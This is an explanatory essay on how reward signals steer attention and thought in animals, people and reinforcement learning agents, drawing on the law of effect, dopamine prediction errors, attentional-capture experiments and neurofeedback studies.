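# How Reward Signals Steer Attention and Thought in Brains and Learning Machines

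## What reward, attention, thought selection and explicit goals are

A reward signal is a number, or its counterpart in a brain, that measures how good the present moment is and is used for learning or control. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how reward affects behaviour. Engineers have built the same idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent improves through trial and error, guided by a score. Most of this work concerns outward actions, such as pressing a lever or making a move in a game. But reward also seems to affect what happens before an action, including what an animal or person notices, what comes to mind, and which ideas last long enough to matter.

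Someone sitting in a stuffy room thinks, "I could open the window". Sometimes the person gets up and opens it, and sometimes the thought fades and another takes its place. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has built a theory of the brain around this example. Suppose that a reward signal determines whether the person acts on the thought. The thought is about a window, a latch and cooler air, but the signal is only a number that can be higher or lower, and a value of 3 contains no information about windows. How can it favour this thought over a thought about lunch?

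An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* gives a harder version of the puzzle. A researcher makes a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires, and he feels ashamed. According to the essay, this shame comes largely from mostly hardwired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have no representation of "scientist" or "admiration". The researcher learned those concepts during his life, so evolution could not have determined in advance which of his neurons would represent them, yet they affect how he feels.

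In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, learned or given, by which an agent picks its next action or thought. In many systems, an actor holds the policy and proposes what to do, while a critic predicts how good the result will be. The mathematics does not restrict the actor to movements. If its outputs include recalling a name or imagining a route, the actor takes part in thought selection, which is whatever determines which possible thoughts an agent has next and which it keeps. Attention is the favoured processing of some inputs or memories over others. It often goes together with thought selection, since a person who attends to the heat in a room is more likely to think of the window, but a siren draws attention whether or not any useful thought follows.

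### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes, gave an early account of how reward can favour one response over another. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated the law of effect. When satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response to a situation, the connection between the two becomes firmer, and the response is more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The satisfaction need not contain any information about the response, as long as it arrives soon enough. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. He expected a cat to learn the first box fastest and almost certainly never to learn the last.

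Under Thorndike's law of effect, what a reward strengthens also depends partly on what the animal is attending to. According to Thorndike, satisfaction mostly strengthens whatever is prominent in the animal's activity at the time, so a cat that pushes the right button with its nose while mainly clawing at a gap learns less from its escape than one that was intent on the button.

Thorndike believed that the law, together with the effect of repetition, also explained reasoning. A child learns to say "triangle" to red, blue, wooden and paper triangles. Because the shape is always present while the colour and material vary, the word becomes firmly tied to the shape and only loosely tied to the rest. A history of reward can therefore teach a child to pick out an abstract feature without the child having set out to find it. Thorndike explained the link between thinking and doing in the same way,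 holding that the idea of getting out of bed gets a child out of bed only if training has joined the idea to the act. He had tested his claims about cats in experiments, but he supported the extension to thought mostly with everyday examples, and it remained a conjecture.

Critics objected that the law was circular, because if "satisfying" means only "whatever strengthens a response", the law is true by definition. Meehl (1950) took up this objection in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. Thorndike had a partial defence, because he defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. An experimenter can therefore find out what a rat seeks in one setting and then predict what will teach it something in another. The problem hardly arises for artificial agents, since the designer usually writes down the reward before learning starts.

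Another criticism is that the law conflates two effects. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect*, a 2026 article, distinguishes between rewarded behaviour becoming more frequent and the possibility that it also becomes less varied, for which the evidence is less settled. If the same holds for thinking, reward might make one idea come up more often, or it might narrow the range of ideas that come up.

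Thorndike's account also left out expectation, which later experiments showed to be central to learning. The psychologist Eliot Hearst (1999) explains that Thorndike thought animals did not associate a response with its outcome, but came to "feel like" making the response.

### The prediction error

In the late 1960s Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, and then added a second cue beside it. The rats learned nothing new about the second cue, although the outcome followed it every time. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, treat this result as a turning point, because it tied learning to the gap between what an animal predicts and what it gets. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the idea into a rule that works from moment to moment:

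δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and r is the reward on that step. V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions, from each state, of the reward still to come. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that at γ = 0 only immediate reward counts, and that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. The prediction error, δ, is how much better or worse things have turned out than the critic predicted.

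Let V(s) = 2, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and V(s′) = 5. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The agent has received no reward, but its prospects have improved, and that is enough to reinforce whatever led to the improvement. Had the prediction stayed at 2, the error would have been −0.2, because a step has gone by and the expected reward is no closer. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) gives the intuition that, to the extent a sudden jump in value was predictable, the critic had set the value of the earlier states too low.

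The critic and the actor use the same error differently. The critic uses it to correct its prediction, so with a step size of 0.1 it would raise V(s) from 2 to 2.25. The actor makes whatever it has just produced more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. If the agent's "state" includes what it is thinking about, then the step from "this room is stuffy" to "I could open the window" can itself produce a positive error, before the agent opens the window. Whether a particular brain or machine works like this is an empirical question.

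There is good evidence that brains use something close to δ. Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997 that many dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward did not arrive, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived. Dudhabhate and Costa report that 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons respond this way. They also describe a later experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats and restored the learning that Kamin's procedure blocks. This experiment is stronger evidence than a matching firing pattern because it shows that the signal can cause learning.

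A single number for reward is a useful but idealised description of what dopamine does. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cues went together, with no reward involved. The release also tracked errors in those predictions.

### How a number can reach a thought

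Reward can affect thought indirectly. Another component produces the thought and all of its content, through association, memory or partly by chance. The reward signal then strengthens, weakens, keeps or ends the thought.

Learning also needs a short-lived record of what has just happened. In many models, each recently active connection keeps a temporary mark, called an eligibility trace. The prediction error goes out to all the connections alike, but only the marked ones change, so one number can affect each connection differently. Something like this seems to occur in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from the cortex and a large supply of dopamine. Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that connections there became lastingly stronger only when dopamine arrived within a limited time after the cells on both sides had fired.

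This way of assigning credit is crude. If a person thinks of the window and of a colleague at nearly the same time, a reward that follows will strengthen both thoughts. The two thoughts may have to occur separately many times before it becomes clear which one led to the reward. The signal also cannot strengthen a thought that never occurs.

### Explicit goals and the devaluation test

None of these mechanisms requires the agent to represent its goal. A cached value is a stored average of how well something has gone in the past, regardless of the present context. A context-specific value is an estimate the agent makes now from what it knows about the present situation.

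To see the difference, suppose a rat runs a maze where the best route on the left leads to 4 units of food and the best route on the right leads to 3. After many runs, the rat has a high cached value for turning left. An experimenter then places the rat directly in the left-hand food box, which now has only 1 unit. The cached value of turning left does not change, because the rat has not made that turn since the food was reduced. A rat that combines its knowledge of the maze with its knowledge of the boxes will go right on the next run.

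An explicit goal is an outcome that an agent represents and uses to choose its actions, so that its choices change at once when the outcome loses its value or the actions stop producing it. A person's mental image of cool air is not an explicit goal if it plays no part in getting them out of their chair. A reinforcement learning agent can do well at the task of maximising reward without representing that task, so maximising reward need not be its explicit goal, although textbooks sometimes call it the goal of every such agent.

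In a devaluation test, researchers look for an explicit goal by making an outcome worthless to the animal. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, now disconnected from the food, so the rats could not learn the pellets' new value by pressing. The injected rats pressed less from the start, even though they had never felt sick after pressing the lever. They seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets are now unpleasant. Shea and colleagues (2008), in *Concepts in Decision Making*, call this kind of immediate sensitivity the signature of goal-directed control.

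This counts against the law of effect as a complete account of learning, since an animal that had only a strengthened bond between situation and response would have kept pressing. But Adams found in 1982 that rats can keep pressing if they are trained for longer. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as before. The rats with more training had formed roughly the kind of habit that Thorndike described.

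The test can mislead in both directions. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness, so a rat that keeps pressing may simply not have discovered that it dislikes the food. (Rescorla later questioned whether the extra tasting was necessary.) Conversely, a rat that presses less may not have an explicit goal. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that devaluing a reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, so the change in behaviour might come from an evaluator that is sensitive to present needs, without the animal representing the outcome and choosing its actions accordingly. A second kind of test, in which the food stays attractive but pressing no longer produces it, helps to separate these possibilities. An animal with an explicit goal should stop pressing in that case too.

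### Three ways in which reward may steer thought

**Learning from past reward** changes an agent's connections, so that it later thinks or attends differently even if no reward is present. Someone who has often found relief by opening windows may notice and think of the window sooner in the next stuffy room, even without a goal in mind.

**Evaluation in the moment** uses the signal to grade the current thought, and the grade helps to keep the thought or end it. This need not involve learning. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, keeps swimming while the concentration of a nutrient rises. When the concentration falls, it tumbles more often and sets off in a random new direction. It tends to reach food this way without a map or a picture of food. In a brain, dopamine may serve both learning and control. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites recent single-neuron recordings which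 suggest that part of what researchers took for a learning signal in dopamine may reflect the ongoing regulation of behaviour.

**Planning towards a represented outcome** means starting with a goal, such as cooler air in the room, and looking for a way to reach it, such as opening the window or door or using a fan. Reward affects planning through the value of the outcome. Only this way of steering needs an explicit goal. If the street outside fills with smoke, the plan to open the window immediately stops making sense, but a habit of reaching for the latch may persist for a while.

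All three can occur within a few seconds of each other. Past reward brings the window to mind, a present signal keeps the thought going, and a plan provides a route around the desk. An observer can't tell how much each contributed just by watching the person cross the room. Their contributions can also change with practice. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs planning and cached values in parallel and acts on whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning tends to guide action early, when experience is scarce, and cached values do so later. On this view, an explicit goal can guide the first hundred presses of a lever but no longer affect the five hundredth.

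## Attention drawn to things that used to be rewarded

Like a habit of pressing a lever, a habit of looking can outlast the goal behind it. People who have earned money by finding red shapes still tend to notice them after the payments stop, even when doing so gets in their way. Psychologists call this value-driven attentional capture. Experimenters can measure it in milliseconds and ensure that looking at the previously rewarded shapes no longer serves any purpose.

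### The standard experiment

In the initial training phase of *Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), 26 people searched a ring of six coloured circles for a red or green one, then pressed a key to report whether the line inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of them, a correct response usually earned five cents when the target was red and one cent when it was green. For the other half, green usually earned more. Nobody told them this, so they had to learn it over 1,008 trials. The correct key depended only on the line, so the training did not tie the larger reward to either key.

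The payments stopped in the test phase. People now looked for the shape that differed from the others, such as a diamond among circles, and again reported the line inside it. Each shape had a different colour, the target was never red or green, and the experimenters told people to ignore colour. On half of the 480 trials, one of the other shapes was red or green.

People took an average of 665 milliseconds to respond when neither colour was present, 673 when the low-reward colour was present, and 681 when the high-reward colour was present. The colour that used to bring the larger reward therefore slowed responses by 16 milliseconds, with no change in errors. Another 24 people, who had only 240 training trials but larger payments, responded in almost the same times (667, 675 and 682). When 19 of them took the test again 4 to 21 days later, without more training, the high-reward colour still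 slowed them by 16 milliseconds.

The coloured shape might have slowed people in some general way without drawing their attention to it, so Anderson and colleagues also looked at the following trial. People were 66 milliseconds slower when the target appeared where the high-reward colour had just been than when it appeared elsewhere. Responses are often slower at a place that people have just attended to and then turned their attention away from. *Value-driven attentional capture enhances distractor representations in early visual cortex* (Itthipuripat, Vo and colleagues, 2019) found that the effect reaches an early stage of the brain's visual processing.

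### Why goals and salience do not explain it

For decades, most researchers explained attention by a person's current goals and by physical salience, which is how much something stands out because it is bright, large or sudden. On this view, reward could affect attention only by changing a person's goals. In the Association for Psychological Science's *2022 Spence Award Mini Episode*, Brian Anderson gives the example of someone on a date who keeps glancing at a game on the restaurant's television. The person wants to look at their date, so their current goal does not explain the glances.

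The 2011 experiment was designed to exclude both factors. In the test phase, the goal was to find an odd shape, and colour did not help people find it. Eight people who took the test without training were no slower when red or green was present, so salience did not cause the slowing. To check whether trained people were simply still searching for their old targets, Anderson and colleagues gave ten people the same training for a flat fee of $25. The old target colours did not slow them afterwards.

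Ten people is a small sample for concluding that an effect is absent, and earlier research had shown that former targets can draw attention after very long practice. A difference between colours that had earned high and low rewards would be stronger evidence that reward matters, because people had searched for both equally often. That difference does not always appear. In *Reward predictions bias attentional selection* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2013), both formerly rewarded colours slowed the 16 participants by about the same amount. However, a meta-analysis cited in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect of reward on distraction at about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest but well above zero.

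Many researchers now count selection history, along with goals and salience, as a third influence on attention. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a two-euro coin on the pavement, which people notice because of what coins have been worth to them. Reward is only one part of this history. *Information-driven attentional capture* (Doyle, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of past experience that may bias attention towards things that are neither useful nor conspicuous.

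### Rewards that no response earned

In the training phase, people received money after turning their attention to red. According to Thorndike's law of effect, the money could have strengthened this shift of attention. This would be instrumental learning, in which an animal or person learns to repeat actions that are rewarded. Alternatively, the learning could have been Pavlovian. People might have learned only that red goes with money, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound went with food, and red might have become attractive as a result.

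In 2015, Le Pelley and colleagues ran an experiment in which learning what signals reward and learning what earns it should have had opposite effects on attention. A coloured shape signalled how much a correct response would earn, but it was never the target, and people who looked at it could lose the reward. The high-reward colour distracted people more than the low-reward colour did. If reward strengthened only the acts that led to it, they should have become better at ignoring the high-reward colour.

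Even there, people had to respond correctly to be paid. Bucker and Theeuwes (2016), in *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, removed that requirement. People watched a cross in the middle of a screen and pressed a key whenever it rotated. At other times, a ring of shapes appeared around the cross, one of them blue or yellow. Ten cents always followed one colour and one cent the other, whatever the person did. After 96 of these displays, the payments ended. People then searched for an odd shape as in the earlier experiments, but now everything was grey except for an occasional blue or yellow distractor.

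People took 772 milliseconds to respond with the high-reward colour present, 768 with the low-reward colour, and 733 with neither. The slower responses with either colour present are weak evidence of an effect of reward, because a single coloured shape among grey ones stands out anyway. The four-millisecond difference between the two colours could easily be chance, but people were also less accurate with the high-reward colour, by a small but statistically reliable margin (80 per cent against 82).

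The coloured shape might still have drawn people's attention to one side during training, and the money could then have rewarded that shift. Bucker and Theeuwes therefore ran a second experiment with the coloured shape at the centre of the screen, where people were already looking. In the test, response times were 729 milliseconds with the high-reward colour, 720 with the low-reward colour and 682 with neither, and this time the nine-millisecond difference between the colours was reliable. Each analysis included 24 people. Pavlovian learning seems to be enough to produce capture, although instrumental learning may add to it when people have to look at something to get paid.

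The learning may still depend on what people attend to, as Thorndike had claimed about his cats. Garre-Frutos and colleagues had 153 people do a search task in which one distractor colour signalled ten times as many points as another. Some people occasionally had to report the distractor's colour, and others had to report which side it had been on. Among those who reported colour, the high-reward distractor slowed responses by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-reward one did. Among those who reported the side, the difference was 1.2 milliseconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who knew more about the link between colour and points also showed more capture, but this did not account for the difference between the groups. In Bucker and Theeuwes's training phase there was little to look at apart from the colours, which may be why people learned about them without having to report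 them.

### Incentive salience

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use the term "incentive salience" for the attractiveness that a cue acquires when it predicts reward. They distinguish it from pleasure, since a cue can make an animal "want" something that it does not much enjoy. Incentive salience is easiest to see in sign-tracking. When a lever slides into a cage shortly before food arrives elsewhere, some rats approach the lever and gnaw it, although touching it does not bring the food. In *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024) regard attentional capture by reward cues as a human counterpart of this behaviour.

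Berridge's theory holds that a cue's attractiveness depends on the animal's present state as well as its past learning. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Berridge reported that rats avoided a lever that predicted an unpleasantly salty liquid. When the experimenters then depleted the rats of salt for the first time, the rats approached the lever as soon as they saw it again, before tasting the liquid in that state. A cached value could not have changed so quickly. Approaching the lever did not produce salt, so the rats were not pursuing an explicit goal either.

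Something similar may happen in people. In the 2013 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, the 16 participants still earned money during the test phase, and the amount depended on the target's shape, not on colour. The old colours distracted them more when the current target had recently been paying well, and also just after a payment larger than expected. After a payment smaller than expected, the old colours showed no sign of capturing attention. If the result holds up in larger samples, past reward determines which colours can draw attention, and a present reward signal strengthens or weakens their influence.

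### Changing what the outcome is worth

Researchers can apply the devaluation test to attention as well as to lever pressing. In some early studies, people learned that a picture signalled a chocolate smell or a drink, and then ate chocolate or drank until they no longer wanted any. One study found that the picture then drew somewhat less attention, while others found no change. Le and colleagues point out that people weren't penalised for looking at the picture, so they may have looked on purpose. De Tommaso and Turatto (2021), in *Testing reward‐cue attentional salience*, noted that few studies had examined the question.

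Le and colleagues designed a stricter test. People won a fruit on each trial by moving their eyes quickly to a diamond. A lemon might be worth 500 points and a banana 10, and the points later became money. The colour of another shape on the screen signalled which fruit was available, but people lost the fruit if they looked at that shape. Over 384 training trials, they still looked at it more often when its colour signalled the more valuable fruit.

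The experimenters then announced new values for the fruits, but each colour still signalled the same fruit. Some people continued to see which fruit they had won. Others learned only that they had won a fruit, so they had to rely on the announcement.

| New values | Did people see which fruit they won? | Attention over the next 192 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both fruits worth 10 points (51 people) | Half did | Still favoured the old high-value colour |
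| Both fruits worth 500 points (55 people) | Half did | Still favoured the old high-value colour |
| No change (28 people) | No | Still favoured the old high-value colour |
| Values swapped (29 people) | No | No clear preference |
| Values swapped (29 people) | Yes | Shifted to the new high-value colour, most clearly in the fastest eye movements |

When the fruits became equal in value, everyone could state the new values correctly, and almost everyone knew which colour went with which fruit, but their attention did not change. If attention had depended on their current goals, the preference should have disappeared at once. In a lever-pressing rat, this result would suggest a cached value.

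But instructions alone don't change a cached value, and when the values swapped, an announcement was enough to remove the old preference. A simple cached value also doesn't explain why the preference lasted through 192 trials when people could see that they were winning fruits of equal worth, since their experience should gradually have corrected it. Le and colleagues suggest that changing what one's attention favours takes effort, and that people make the effort only when one outcome is now better than another. They proposed this to reconcile the results of their experiments, so it needs to be tested separately. Some of the comparisons after the swap also fell just short of statistical significance.

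Even the people whose attention adapted to the new values did not act in line with their goal of earning points. Looking at either colour cancelled the reward, so the best policy was to look at neither. Yet once the values had swapped and people had seen the results, they tended to look at the colour that signalled the larger prize, and so lost that prize more often than the smaller one. This looks more like the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats at the lever than like planning. The best reading is that capture depends on a stored value, which knowledge can partly revise, and not on an explicit goal.

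### A reward cue against an intention

People can still overrule a reward cue if they have enough time. In *Mixed signals*, Preciado, Munneke and Theeuwes (2017) briefly showed people a coloured disc on each side of a screen. One colour meant that a fast, correct response could earn points. After a gap of 100 or 1,000 milliseconds, a striped patch appeared on each side for 40 milliseconds, and people reported which way the tilted one leaned. The experimenters scored them on d′, a measure of how well people can tell the two tilts apart.

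In the first experiment, the reward colour did not predict where the tilted patch would appear, so attending to it gave no advantage. The 27 people in the analysis scored about 1.73 when the patch appeared on the same side as the reward colour and 1.56 when it appeared on the other side. The scores were almost the same after both gaps, so attention had gone to the reward colour and stayed there for a full second.

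In the second experiment, 42 people knew that the tilted patch would appear opposite the reward colour three times out of four. After 1,000 milliseconds, they had managed to move their attention away from the reward colour, scoring 1.62 on the opposite side and 1.23 on the side of the reward colour.

Preciado and colleagues conclude that reward influences attention early and that voluntary control can overcome it later. The evidence for the later stage is good, but the evidence for the early stage is less clear. After 100 milliseconds, people in the second experiment did no better on the side of the reward colour, and they did worse there than on trials without that colour. They may already have been suppressing that side, or the conflict may have impaired them more generally. The reward colour also still signalled available points, so these experiments show how an intention competes with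 a current prospect of reward. It may compete differently with a colour that was rewarded only in the past.

### When reward teaches what to look for

In the examples so far, reward made people look at things they were trying to ignore, but it can also teach an animal what to search for. An attentional template is a representation of the features that matter at the moment, such as yellow for someone looking for a taxi in New York.

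Jahn, Markov and colleagues (2024), in *Learning attentional templates for value-based decision-making*, trained two monkeys to choose one of three coloured shapes by looking at it. The closer the chosen shape's colour was to a hidden best colour, the more drops of liquid the monkey received. Once a monkey was choosing well, which took about 100 trials on average, the experimenters changed the best colour without warning. The two monkeys picked the best available shape 65 and 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. After a change, one of them beat chance within 15 trials and the other within 7.

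A reinforcement learning model matched the monkeys' behaviour well. It stores an expected reward for every colour on a colour wheel, and the template is the colour with the highest expected reward. Suppose the template is orange, and the monkey chooses a reddish shape and receives more liquid than the model predicted. This positive prediction error raises the expected reward for red and similar colours, so the template moves a little towards red. After a large change in the best colour, the model fits better if it erases the template and then learns a new one.

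Jahn and colleagues also recorded from 890 neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. The template they estimated from the neurons' activity also moved towards the chosen colour after a better-than-expected reward. The model predicted a small movement away from the chosen colour after a disappointing reward, but this did not appear in the neural activity. Recordings alone cannot establish that these neurons guided the monkeys' search.

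In the capture experiments, an old colour interfered with a search for something else, and could keep doing so for days. The monkeys' template, by contrast, was the colour they were searching for, and they lost the old template as they learned the new one. The template differs from an explicit goal because it represents the colour to look for, not the drink that the colour leads to. Nobody tested whether the monkeys would abandon it at once if the drink lost its value. The experiment does show that a series of small corrections from a single number can build something that organises a search much as a goal would.

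The recordings also suggest how a number that carries no information about what is being valued can help to select one thing over another. Pink was valuable when the template was red, and teal was valuable when it was blue, but the neurons represented high value the same way in both cases. The colour itself was barely detectable in their activity. A mechanism that chooses between the shapes could therefore compare values without any information about colour, because the template had already determined each colour's value.

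### Does this reach thought?

These experiments all concern looking, and none measured which ideas came to mind. A delay of 16 milliseconds is also too short to matter in most decisions, and Preciado and colleagues found that people can redirect their attention within a second.

Anderson says in the interview with the Association for Psychological Science that what people attend to determines what information they have when they reason about what to do. Pearson and Harris (2026), in *Attentional capture by signals of reward influences value-based decision-making*, report that capture carries over into choices between options of different value. Le and colleagues go further and suggest that attention may automatically favour some possible goals and courses of action over others. If they are right, a person could weigh the options sensibly and still choose badly, because past reward had influenced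 which options they noticed.

The average delay also understates how much capture can matter when several things compete to be noticed first. In Le and colleagues' task, people lost the whole reward for a trial if they glanced in the wrong direction, and they kept making such glances although they knew the rule. The capture experiments show that past reward can favour one input over another without help from a current goal. They were not designed to test whether it can do the same for memories or ideas, which first have to be brought to mind, whereas a colour on a screen is visible whether or not anyone has learned to value it.

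## Mice that learned to repeat a rewarded pattern of brain activity

Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, tested whether reward can favour activity that arises within the brain. They chose a firing pattern for a few neurons in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement. Whenever a mouse produced that pattern, a laser rewarded it by making its dopamine neurons fire. The mice then produced the pattern more often, as they would a rewarded action under Thorndike's law of effect.

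### Seven tones and two target patterns

Ten of the mice carried a light-sensitive protein in the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region, so blue light from an implanted fibre made these neurons fire. Six control mice had the same surgery and received the same light, but their neurons lacked the protein.

Electrodes recorded tens of neurons in each mouse's motor cortex, and the experimenters arbitrarily picked two groups of two to four of these neurons. Every half-second, a computer compared each group's firing with a baseline from the same day and gave it one of four levels. The lowest level meant less firing than in 90 per cent of the baseline samples, and the highest meant more than in 90 per cent. The computer then subtracted one group's level from the other's. Each of the seven possible differences, from −3 to 3, had its own tone, between 5 and 19 kilohertz.

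The lowest and highest tones marked the two targets. A mouse heard the lowest tone when the first group was very active and the second very quiet, and the highest tone when the reverse was true. The two patterns were equally rare in spontaneous activity. Dopamine stimulation followed only the low-tone target, starting 1.5 seconds after the mouse reached it and lasting two seconds. The high-tone target served as a control, because if the stimulation had simply made the mice more excitable, both patterns should have become more common.

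Training took four daily sessions. From the second session on, the stimulated mice produced the rewarded pattern more often than expected from their baseline activity, and they came to favour it over the unrewarded one. The control mice did neither. The clearest evidence that reward acted on one particular pattern comes from five of the stimulated mice, which each reliably preferred the rewarded pattern in both of the last two sessions. The other five, as a group, produced it more often but did not come to prefer it to the unrewarded pattern.

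The neurons also changed how they fired together. A mouse can reach the target when neurons firing independently happen to produce the right pattern, or when a common input drives them together. Athalye and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in firing the neurons shared during the three seconds before each success. In the five learners, the shared portion grew with training. It did not grow in the poor learners, the controls, or nearby neurons that had no effect on the tone. In the learners, the shared variation also gradually aligned with the difference in activity between the two groups of neurons, which was the only thing that changed the tone. The task required neither change, since independent firing would still have hit the target sometimes. So reward seems to have reorganised the activity as well as making one pattern more frequent. Rui Costa, a senior author of the study,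 later found something similar in behaviour. The Allen Institute quotes him as saying that reinforcing one action changes "the entire behavioral structure".

### How pure a case this is

The mice had no reason to favour this pattern before the experiment. The experimenters chose the neurons and the direction in which their firing had to change, and the burst of dopamine carried no information about either choice.

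Dopamine probably did not act directly on the recorded neurons, because the experimenters stimulated the opposite side of the brain from the one they recorded, and most connections from the ventral tegmental area stay on their own side. The stimulation also did not change the neurons' average firing rates. Athalye and colleagues think the learning took place in loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a set of deep structures that includes the striatum. They suggest that one part of the striatum works as an actor that selects patterns of cortical activity, while another works as a critic that learns the value of the tones. A critic could also help bridge the 1.5-second delay, because once the low tone had acquired value, its onset could immediately produce a positive prediction error. *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence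 from rodents that inhibiting the basal ganglia prevents this kind of learning.

Athalye and colleagues found that no overt movement became more frequent and that the mice did not come to prefer any part of the box. This suggests that the mice had not simply learned a movement, such as a paw twitch, that was accompanied by the neural pattern, although the researchers could not rule out very subtle movements.

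The bigger limitation is that the neurons were in motor cortex, which is not where an animal deliberates. There is no sign that the rewarded pattern stood for a memory, an option or a plan. Applying the result to thoughts requires assuming that reward can select activity in the same way in other parts of the cortex.

The mice may also have had an explicit goal. The tone fell as their neurons approached the rewarded pattern, so a mouse that had learned that low tones precede rewarding stimulation could have been trying to lower the tone. It would then have produced the pattern as a way to do that, even if it had no idea what its neurons were doing. Athalye and colleagues did not report a devaluation test or a session in which the low tone no longer brought stimulation, either of which could have helped settle this.

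Experiments on other kinds of self-stimulation give mixed evidence about whether the behaviour is goal-directed. In *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement* (2018), mice poked their noses into a port to stimulate neurons in their own striatum, and their rate of poking changed when the link between poke and stimulation was weakened, which is typical of goal-directed behaviour. But the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) describes mice that pressed a lever for dopamine stimulation, some of which kept pressing even when the stimulation came with a shock to the feet. Sitaram and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys learned to change their neural activity with stimulation of the brain's reward centres as their only feedback, so a guiding tone is not always necessary, although Athalye's mice may well have used theirs.

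### Paying people for a pattern they cannot name

People can describe what they were trying to do, so it is easier to tell whether they had a goal. In decoded neurofeedback, a person lies in a brain scanner while a computer program estimates how closely their brain activity resembles a target pattern. The program has been trained on earlier scans of the same person. The closer the match, the more money the person earns.

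In *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (2011), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues showed ten people striped patches tilted at three angles. A program learned to identify the angle from activity in V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas of the cortex. The experimenters then assigned each person one angle at random and never mentioned it. On each trial of the next stage, they showed no patch and asked people to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to make a green disc as large as possible. The disc was larger the more closely their activity matched the pattern for the assigned angle, and their bonus depended on its average size.

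In the first 30 trials, the match was no better than chance, but it improved within the first day. After five or ten days of training, people were also better at recognising faint patches at the assigned angle, but not at the other two. Those who had produced the pattern most strongly during training improved most. Six others who took the before-and-after tests without training did not improve.

To check whether people were aware of what they were learning, Shibata and colleagues first asked them what they thought the size of the disc represented, and nobody came close. They then told people that it represented one of the three angles and asked which one, and the choices were indistinguishable from guessing. The answers to the first question are convincing evidence that people were unaware, because anyone who had worked out the scheme would probably have said so. The second test is weaker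 evidence, since with ten people it could detect only widespread awareness.

*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016) targeted patterns of brain activity that go with high or low confidence in a perceptual judgement. When the experimenters asked participants how they had made the disc larger, one said they had been counting, another had concentrated on the disc, and another had thought about food. Nine of the ten participants later guessed which group they had been in, and did no better than chance. But they guessed two or five months after the experiment, so they may have forgotten something they once suspected.

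The participants had an explicit goal: a large disc and the money that came with it. But they did not know which brain activity would produce a large disc, so they could not reason their way to it. Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021), in *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, describe the same arrangement in five later experiments, with targets that included liking for faces and the reduction of fear. People could earn up to 300 yen on a single trial.

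People may not even need the general aim of changing their brain activity to learn this way. In the closest human parallel to the mice, described in *Neurofeedback* (2024), people believed they were in a study of how the brain processes reward. They did not know that the rewards depended on particular patterns of their brain activity, but some came to produce more of those patterns anyway.

### How reward finds the pattern

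People's ability to learn this at all is puzzling. In the experiment by Shibata and colleagues, the program used an average of 239 small blocks of visual cortex. If each block's activity could go up or down independently, there would be 2²³⁹ combinations, or roughly 9 × 10⁷¹, but people completed at most 180 trials a day. Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, criticised the experiment partly on these grounds, and also argued that the improvement in vision could come from stronger connections between V1/V2 and later visual areas, without lasting change in V1 or V2.

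Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues showed in *Response to Comment on “Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation”* that spontaneous activity is far from random. Ten underlying patterns accounted for about 60 per cent of its variation, compared with about 4 per cent if the blocks had been independent. Patterns from scans of people looking at real patches accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation when there was nothing to look at. Each brain was already producing activity that resembled the target from time to time, and reward only had to reinforce it. This answers Huang's point about the size of the search more fully than the question of where the lasting change took place.

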